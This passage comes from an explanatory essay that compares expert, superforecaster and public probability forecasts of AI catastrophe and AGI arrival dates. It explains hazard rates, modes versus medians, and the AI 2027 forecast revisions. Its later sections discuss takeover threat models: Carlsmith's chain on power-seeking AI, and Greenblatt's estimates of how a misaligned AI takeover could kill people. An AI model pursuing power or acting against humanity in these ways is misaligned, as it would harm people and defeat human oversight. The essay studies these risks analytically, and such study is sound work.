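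For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments take no new precautions. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, both fell to about 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

The two highest figures are about 60 times the 0.35% that the 2022 tournament's domain experts gave for roughly the same date. Most of that gap is probably due to different definitions of "catastrophic". The Delphi study counted anything that caused more than one million deaths, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million. The Delphi study also counted losses of more than $100 billion and non-financial harms such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold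 at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

LEAP's question about smaller disasters is therefore a better comparison, since it has the same $100 billion threshold. LEAP's experts implied a chance of about 16% by 2031, which is roughly similar to the Delphi figures. The comparison is still loose because LEAP's question covered a single event, while the Delphi experts also rated slow harms such as unemployment and environmental damage, which could pass $100 billion without any single event.

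Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the 18 risks together, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if they were independent, but only 10% if any one disaster would bring about all the others. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI-designed pathogen plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

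Saeri and colleagues also say their panel may be unusually worried. Its members are specialists in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own area. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% took part.

### Safety leaders

People who work on preventing these disasters give much higher numbers. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

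The question didn't mention AI, so a collapse from another cause would also count. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if no present-day humans were around.

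A critic objected that the summit had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent holders of those ideas, and then polled them. The critic thought the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, yet the write-up called them the field's leaders and key thinkers. An organiser agreed that the event selected for such views, since it was about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and many people had probably answered before reading them. The organiser added that the answers varied widely.

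The reply deals with the memos better than with the invitations. People who think the risk is 0.1% rarely make a career of reducing it, and the wide range of estimates among those who do (here 5% to 95%) doesn't make up for the missing sceptics. The survey is good evidence of what this community believes, but its estimates of the risk need to be lowered a lot, though nobody knows by how much.

### Statements by individuals

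In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that the danger did not come from current models (Fox Business, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*).

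Hubinger's statement is unusual in including an event, a probability and a date. Other well-known people have given probabilities without a deadline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25% that things go "really, really badly". In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction a probability of at least 10%.

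Others gave a period but no probability. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), but "meaningful" could mean 1% or 30%.

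Some individuals also give very low estimates for catastrophe by a specific date. In Hadshar's comparison table, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, while Fodor gives a 0.0005% chance of extinction by the same year. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, but that can hardly explain why the estimates differ by a factor of 20,000.

Forecasters often give the number 10%. Axios suggests that inside an AI lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. If so, it is too imprecise to distinguish from 5% or 20%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10.0% from 241 language models given the AI Impacts extinction question, which sets no date. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models learned from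 much the same human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence about the risk.

### The risk per year

Forecasts for different dates are easier to compare as hazard rates. Suppose the hazard is constant within each period. If S₁ is the survival probability at the start of a period of n years and S₂ the survival probability at its end, the yearly hazard is

h = 1 − (S₂/S₁)^(1/n)

If AI progress is rapid, the forecasts of LEAP's experts imply a survival probability of 99% at the end of 2030 and 95% at the end of 2050. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.9596, and its twentieth root is 0.9979, so the average hazard between those dates is 0.21% a year, or about one in 480. Survival drops another five percentage points, to 90%, by the end of 2100, but this drop takes 50 years instead of 20, so the average hazard falls to 0.11% a year.

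| Median forecasts of catastrophe | Up to end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.22% a year | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Tournament domain experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

In three of the four rows, the yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050. In the rapid scenario, it is already at that level before 2031, which makes sense because the scenario assumes human-level AI by 2030. The yearly risk falls after 2050 in all four rows. As with the AI Impacts answers, this may mean that forecasters expect the danger to pass, or only that they gave the later date little thought.

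Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. That is roughly five times the LEAP figure for rapid progress, and Hubinger's estimate is for a worse event. If present models pose no such danger, the risk must be concentrated in the later years. For example, if there were no risk before 2030, the risk after that would have to be about 1.6% a year.

These rates come with a warning. The median at each date is the middle answer for that date, and a different person may have given it each time. Take three invented forecasters:

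| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard 2031–2050 | Hazard 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 1% | 8% | 9% | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| Emil | 0.1% | 5% | 30% | 0.25% | 0.61% |
| Farah | 3% | 4% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Median of the answers | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The medians in the bottom row match LEAP's rapid row exactly and suggest that the risk halves after 2050. None of the forecasters holds that view, and Emil and Farah both expect the risk to more than double. To find out whether experts expect the risk to fall, a researcher would have to calculate each person's hazard rates and then take the medians of those rates.

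### Where the disagreement comes from

Published forecasts for 2100 range from 0.38% to 25%, even without counting those from individuals. Part of that range comes from differences in the questions. The tournament's domain experts thought catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, so asking the same people about a different event can change the forecast by a factor of four. LEAP's forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of five depending on the assumption about AI progress.

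A real difference between groups remains, and it can be very large when participants are chosen for their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives figures for the 22 worried and sceptical forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. The worried group gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance and the sceptics gave it 0.12%, a 167-fold difference. When the institute asked about a wider event, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics, a 32-fold difference.

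A public audience can be just as self-selected. The median answer at the Harvard book talk was about ten times the median AI researchers gave to nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap mainly to who attended and to differences in the survey, including a phrase they added about AI development going "unimpeded". They also note that AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

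The tournament had a milder version of the problem. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent cause. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* wrote that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more easily convinced by arguments about the end of the world. Nobody tested their personalities, so this is a guess. But participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their forecasts reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of AI.

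Another reader noted that the public's estimates fell a long way when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages, and asked whether the percentage format had also raised the experts' figures. An institute staff member, speaking personally, thought the effect would be smaller for participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed, but pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a lot.

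## Why do the most likely year, the median and the tail differ so much?

One person's forecast can contain dates decades apart, and readers go wrong when they compare one kind of date with another. The best-documented case concerns the arrival of advanced AI, not a catastrophe. In April 2025 a research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI companies automate programming early in 2027 and build superintelligence within about a year. In one of its two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was the lead author, and Eli Lifland worked on the forecasts.

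Neither of them thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. (By AGI the project means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.)

### Why the story takes place in 2027

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting of *AI 2027* began in early 2024. It slipped to 2028 in February 2025, when the story was nearly finished and changing its dates would have taken a lot of work. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts for readability, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least as fast.

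A step-by-step story also tends to give a date that is too early. Someone who adds up the steps of a project may get four months but still expect it to take six, because something unforeseen usually goes wrong. Such delays are hard to include in a story because nobody knows what will cause them.

Lifland points out a related problem with choosing the most likely event at every step. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of a very strange event. In any month, the most likely outcome is that nothing strange happens, so a story built this way would never include a strange event. But over three years, the chance of at least one is 67%.

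### Three dates from one simulation

Since December 2025 the AI Futures Project has based its forecasts on a simulation, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Each run draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as how quickly coding ability is growing, and calculates when each milestone arrives. Many runs give a distribution of dates.

A simulation-based forecast can give three different dates: the most likely year, the median of all the runs, and the date from a single run in which every quantity has its median value. Despite its name, this last date, the "date with median parameters", can be quite different from the median of all the runs.

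An invented example shows why. Suppose AI has to pass through two stages to reach AGI. The first takes 2, 3 or 10 years and the second takes 1, 2 or 12 years. All the possibilities are equally likely, and the stages are independent. There are nine possible totals:

| | Second stage takes 1 year | 2 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage takes 2 years | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 years | 4 | 5 | 15 |
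| 10 years | 11 | 12 | 22 |

The most likely total is 4 years, the only one that appears twice. Adding the median length of each stage gives 3 + 2, or 5 years. The median of the nine totals is higher, at 11 years, because most runs include at least one long delay. Each stage will probably be short, but the chance that both are short is only four in nine.

If a slow first stage always goes with a slow second stage, the only possible totals are 3, 5 and 22 years. The median falls to 5, but the chance of waiting 22 years rises from one in nine to one in three. Lifland thinks the real stages are strongly correlated. If companies can automate coding with little extra computing power and few new ideas, they probably won't need much more of either to reach AGI.

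The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. In December 2025, Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Readers who see a date from the project therefore need to know whose forecast it is, which of the three statistics it is, and whether it includes such adjustments.

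### How newspapers found a long delay

Within a month of the new model's release, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of the dangerous date. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), they mistakenly compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the date the new model gives when its parameters are set to their medians. They also took the new date to be Kokotajlo's view, although the website used Lifland's parameters by default.

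*Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity*, a short news summary from The Gentle Light, reports that Kokotajlo moved his forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. His own median for an automated coder was late 2029.

How far a forecast has moved depends on whether one compares modes or medians. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the mode of Kokotajlo's AGI forecast moved one year, from 2027 to 2028, while the median moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Subtracting the old mode from the new median gives about three and a half years, but this doesn't measure how much the forecast changed because it compares two different statistics.

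The project accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and wrote to the publications. Only one replied, and it denied any error, according to the comments on the clarification.

The headlines also presented revised dates for AI milestones as revised dates for humanity's end. The Guardian's described a delay to the "possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror said it would reveal how long humanity had left. Even in the story's worse ending, more than two years pass between superintelligence and the killing.

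### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both authors' medians for AGI, which its 2026 updates extend:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
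| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | slightly earlier |

The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% and then a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, and Kokotajlo's first two entries are guesses based on those probabilities. The 2030 date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Lifland's first forecasts put AGI late, partly because Lifland discounted the views of people in AI safety, since people who go into the field tend to expect AGI soon. By July 2022 AI had improved at mathematics and general-knowledge tests much faster than Lifland had predicted. Lifland later moved the date from 2038 to 2035, and attributes the change partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner.

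Forecasts moved later in 2025 more because of corrections to the modelling than because of news about AI. With Lifland's median parameters, one version of the old model gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder, while the new model gave December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate coding. The old model had left out the increasing difficulty of making discoveries, and it had a bug. Revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need each added about a year.

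The authors had never fully trusted the old model, so their own medians moved less. According to a tracker by the forecasting company FutureSearch, other forecasters also moved their predictions to later dates during 2025, including the Metaculus community and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

In 2026 both authors moved their forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies mainly on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, after being impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6.

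These two changes matter a great deal. In April 2026 the best horizon at 80% reliability was about 1.5 hours. If a working year has 2,000 hours, getting from there to three years takes 12 doublings, or five and a half years at the old rate. Getting to one year takes 10.4 doublings, or three and a half years at the new rate. (The full model gives earlier dates because it allows the doublings to speed up.)

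In August the AI Futures Project added two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. In a simple version of the second, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The waiting time is then

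5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months,

which gives a date of about May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same people chose the inputs for every method and Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing some of them.

In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved earlier, from mid-2029 to November 2028, but his most likely year moved later, from 2027 to 2028, as one reader noticed. His probability of AGI by the end of 2027 also fell, from 25% to 23%. These changes are consistent, because a forecaster who becomes more confident takes probability away from both very early and very late dates.

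The August forecasts also make a new assumption, that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible and no government steps in to slow it down. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and their authors had not all assumed the same thing. November 2028 is therefore Kokotajlo's median for AGI under that assumption, not his median for what will actually happen. Someone who accepts that median but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules out AGI before then would put the chance of AGI by November 2028 at 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

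Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have remained about four years apart. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that intuition is the biggest source of their disagreement, outside the model itself, about when coding will be fully automated. He says Kokotajlo looks at recent coding agents and feels that full automation is a year or two away, a feeling Lifland doesn't share.

### Where the long right tail comes from

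In December 2025, Lifland's forecast for when an automated coder would arrive had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The median was five years after the 10th percentile and more than 50 years before the 90th. The spread was even wider for superintelligence. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165.

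The most likely year, the median and the tail differ partly because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late. Uncertainty about the speed of progress also pushes late dates back more than it brings early dates forward. In the simple uplift calculation, if the doubling time is half of what Kokotajlo thinks, the automated coder arrives about 11 months sooner. If it is twice as long, the automated coder arrives 21 months later, and if it is four times as long, more than five years later.

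Progress may also slow. AI companies have been increasing their computing power and research staff at rates they can't keep up for long, because chips, electricity, investors' money and skilled people are all limited. If AGI doesn't arrive before this growth slows, each later year will add less progress. Kokotajlo also thinks present methods may lack something important, such as the ability to keep learning on the job or to learn from as few examples as people do, and nobody knows how long it would take to invent what is missing.

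The philosopher Toby Ord has divided Kokotajlo's January 2026 distribution for AGI by US presidential term. The last two columns follow from Ord's figures:

| Presidential term | Probability of AGI | Chance if it has not come before | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 10% a year |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 35% | 10% |
| Later | 24% | – | – |

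The hazard rate rises and then falls. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2033, something has probably gone wrong with the methods that looked promising in 2026, so AGI is less likely to arrive in the next year. This fall produces much of the tail. If the hazard rate stayed at 15% a year after January 2033, the probability of AGI arriving after 2050 would be only about 2%, but in Kokotajlo's distribution it is more than 10%.

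### A panel with a later median

The LEAP panel's median date for AGI is much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that panellists gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

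The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year under the same assumption was 2047.

The institute's headline median of 2050 applies only to futures in which the panel does agree. Multiplying by the 80% chance of agreement lowers the experts' overall chance to 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median at roughly 2057. The panel might also agree only some years after AGI arrives.

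These differences account for some of the gap between LEAP's experts and Kokotajlo, who also assumes progress at full speed, but they are unlikely to account for more than 20 years of it. The experts also expected slower progress in coding. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The median expert expected the length of task AI could complete at that reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

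The same survey shows how a mode can exaggerate a change of mind. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, but the level they most often rated as most likely went from 7 to 8. When two outcomes are nearly tied, a small shift in probability can change the mode.

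### How to describe a distribution to the public

A forecast given as a single year is easy to remember but also easy to misunderstand. Most people told "2030" will take it as a deadline, and if nothing happens that year they will conclude that the forecaster was wrong. A critic of *AI 2027* argued that a story set between 2028 and 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer. An *AI 2027* author replied that using the most likely year is fair if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. *AI 2027* did state its uncertainty, though less prominently than the year in its title.

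Three percentiles give a better idea of the spread than a single date. A reader of the AI Futures Project's website reported that, in one variant of the August model, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of an automated coder were November 2026, October 2027 and May 2031. These dates show that a long delay is more plausible than a very early arrival. Many families use the 25th and 75th percentiles of admission-test scores that American universities publish, but many people don't know what a percentile is, and three dates may confuse them more than one.

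A sentence in ordinary language can do the same job. Ord has suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easy to understand, but "can't rule out" is as vague as Christiano's "meaningful risk". Kokotajlo's January forecast could be stated as "There is a bit more than a one-in-four chance of AGI before 2029 and nearly a two-in-three chance before 2033, but it could easily take until after 2050." This is longer, but a listener wouldn't mistake it for a prediction of a single year.

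Forecasts are also easier to compare when the date stays fixed from one update to the next. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Readers can see that the chance has nearly doubled without knowing whether a date is a mode or a median. The choice of date still matters, because a forecast for 2028 leaves out everything that might happen in the 2030s. One reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked the project to show how its whole distributions had changed, not just the medians.

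When forecasters disagree, a publisher also has to decide whether to combine their forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland's were kept separate. One reader complained of having no reason to shift towards either, while another found it informative that people with much the same evidence expected such different speeds. Averaging the two would be simpler but would hide that disagreement.

For a catastrophe, usually only probabilities by fixed dates are usable. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the LEAP experts' median forecasts put the chance of a catastrophe before the end of the century below 25%, so they don't give a 25th-percentile year or a median year within that period.

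## How does a date for advanced AI become a date for catastrophe?

A forecast of AGI gives dates for a technology. Turning it into a forecast of catastrophe takes two more judgements: how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, and how long after its arrival the catastrophe would come. The three combine in a sum over every year s up to t:

F(t) = Σ a(s) × r(s) × D(t − s)

- F(t) is the probability that AI has caused a catastrophe by year t.
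- a(s) is the probability that dangerous AI arrives in year s.
- r(s) is the risk, the probability that an arrival in year s ever leads to catastrophe.
- D(t − s) is the probability that, if it does, the catastrophe comes within t − s years of the arrival.

"Dangerous AI" can mean any milestone, but all three parts must refer to the same one. It would be a mistake to combine a date for human-level AI with an estimate of the risk from superintelligence. Catastrophes before the milestone need a separate term.

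### A worked example

Suppose dangerous AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, 60% by 2035 and 80% by 2045, and never arrives after 2045. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if it arrives by 2030, when society has had little time to prepare, and 10% if it arrives later. Any catastrophe comes five years after the AI arrives.

Arrivals by 2030 contribute 30% × 20%, or 6%, and those catastrophes happen by 2035. Arrivals from 2031 to 2035 add 30% × 10%, or 3%, for a total of 9% by 2040. Arrivals from 2036 to 2045 add another 2%, for a total of 11% by 2050. The table changes one assumption at a time, with arrivals spread evenly between the given dates.

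| Assumptions | Catastrophe by 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| No delay | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Ten-year delay | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Twenty-year delay | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Same risk (13.75%) whenever AI arrives | 4.1% | 8.3% | 11% |
| Risk twice as high throughout | 12% | 18% | 22% |

The length of the delay greatly affects the forecast for 2035 but not the eventual total, which is 11% in every case. Two people may therefore give different forecasts for 2035 even if they agree on how dangerous AI is.

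The link between early arrival and risk matters most when the arrival forecast changes. If the chance of arrival by 2030 rises from 30% to 50%, while the chance by 2045 stays at 80%, the eventual risk of catastrophe rises from 11% to 13%. If advanced AI were equally risky whenever it arrived, the eventual risk would stay at 11%, and any catastrophe would just be likely to come sooner.

In the original example, the median date for dangerous AI is 2034. Adding the five-year delay gives 2039, but the chance of catastrophe by then is 8.4%, not the 50% that a median date would imply. The conditional median, which assumes that a catastrophe happens, is 2035 rather than 2039, because that assumption removes the futures in which AI never arrives and gives more weight to early arrivals, which are riskier.

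### Carlsmith's chain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk step by step. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them. For a catastrophe to occur, six things have to happen by 2070, and the probability given for each assumes that the earlier ones have happened. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to assess the same premises.

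| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
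| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The first of Carlsmith's six premises is about the arrival of advanced AI, and the other five multiply to a risk of 7.9%. That figure already accounts for the delay between arrival and catastrophe, because a system deployed in 2065 that took over in 2075 would miss the 2070 deadline and not count. Together, the six premises therefore give one point on the curve, F(2070), which is the probability of a catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith notes that a later deadline would raise the probability.

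In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives only the new total. Raising only the two 40% premises to 57% would have doubled the original estimate. The estimate ranged from about 1% with low probabilities for every premise to about 40% with high ones.

The superforecasters gave dangerous AI a higher chance of arriving by 2070 than Carlsmith did, but they put the overall chance of catastrophe at only 1%. They expected people to stop misbehaving systems before the damage became permanent. They also doubted that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Whether it would be is at least partly an ethical question, and a good forecasting record may not help much in answering it.

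### Forecasts that assume AGI

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask people to assume that AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a survey after its 2022 tournament. These are the medians of the 78 superforecasters and roughly two dozen AI specialists who answered:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
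| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI. It rose just as much when they assumed "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. Some of the increase may come from the wording, since the conditional questions were about extinction and did not specify AI as the cause.

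The answers also imply very different delays between AGI and catastrophe. By 2100, any AGI that arrived by 2070 would have existed for at least 30 years. Yet superforecasters put two-thirds of their total risk through 2200 after 2100, compared with a seventh for the specialists. Superforecasters may expect a slow loss of control, or they may just have raised their estimate somewhat to cover the extra century.

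Much of the superforecasters' low unconditional figure came from their view of arrival. They gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, which contributes 13% × 1%, or 0.13%, to the risk of extinction by 2100. That was in the winter of 2022–23. In 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel implied a 40% chance by 2047. Combining their figure with the old 1% gives 0.4%, three times as much, without anyone having become more worried about what AGI would do. (The calculation is rough, because the two groups had different members and used different definitions of AGI.)

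### From takeover to deaths

Many people who work on AI safety forecast a takeover rather than deaths. In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average, and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction.

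Greenblatt considers three ways AI systems could kill people. They might do it to win or keep power. They might expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere. Less plausibly, they might want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and Greenblatt counts such alteration as death.

The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how much the AI systems care about human survival. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a month and probably use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight motive could be enough for them to do it. The motive might come from training, or from trade with other beings who want humans to survive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that such a motive exists, but that it could still fail to save people, for example because competing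 AI systems can't accept any delay.

The resulting chance of extinction is roughly 25%, made up of 15% from industrial expansion, 4% from a wish to harm people and 5% from the takeover itself. If humanity survives, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected share of deaths. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but saw at most a 10–15% chance that the systems would care even slightly about people, which makes extinction the most likely result of a takeover.

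Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives 8.75%, but this is not the chance of extinction within ten years, because Greenblatt counts any extinction within 300 years of the takeover. He expects most of the deaths within a few years, but full extinction might take much longer.

A 50% average death toll could come from many different combinations of small and large disasters, so it doesn't mean a 50% chance of mass death. But the average can't be that high unless the chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies is at least 44%. Combined with Shlegeris's forecast, that implies at least a 15% chance of a takeover in the next ten years that kills more than a tenth of humanity, though some of the deaths could come after those ten years.

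In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 percentage points and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for nine, so counting only one or the other would leave out part of the risk. The forecast covers the ten years after such AI arrives but doesn't say when that will be. For someone who sees a 50% chance of such AI by 2040, the chance that most humans die by 2050 is at least 50% × 20%, or 10%.

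### How long the delay might be

Scott Alexander gives numbers for all three parts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives AGI, meaning AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the time between AGI and a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under 50. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass that point will want humanity gone.

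If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and both curves run in straight lines between Alexander's figures, the point of no return has a median date of around 2060 and about a 35% chance of coming by the end of 2045. Adding the median gap to the median AGI date gives 2044, which is too early, just as adding medians gave too early a date for the two stages on the way to AGI in the previous section. Multiplying the 35% by the 20% risk gives a 7% chance that humanity is at the mercy of a hostile AI by the end of 2045, though the killing might come later.

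Alexander also sees a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause first, and thinks such a pause could delay advanced AI by 20 to 50 years. He hardly lowers the 20% for this, because he expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". Delay does matter for a forecast with a date, because a 30-year pause could bring the chance of catastrophe by 2050 close to zero even if the eventual risk stayed the same.

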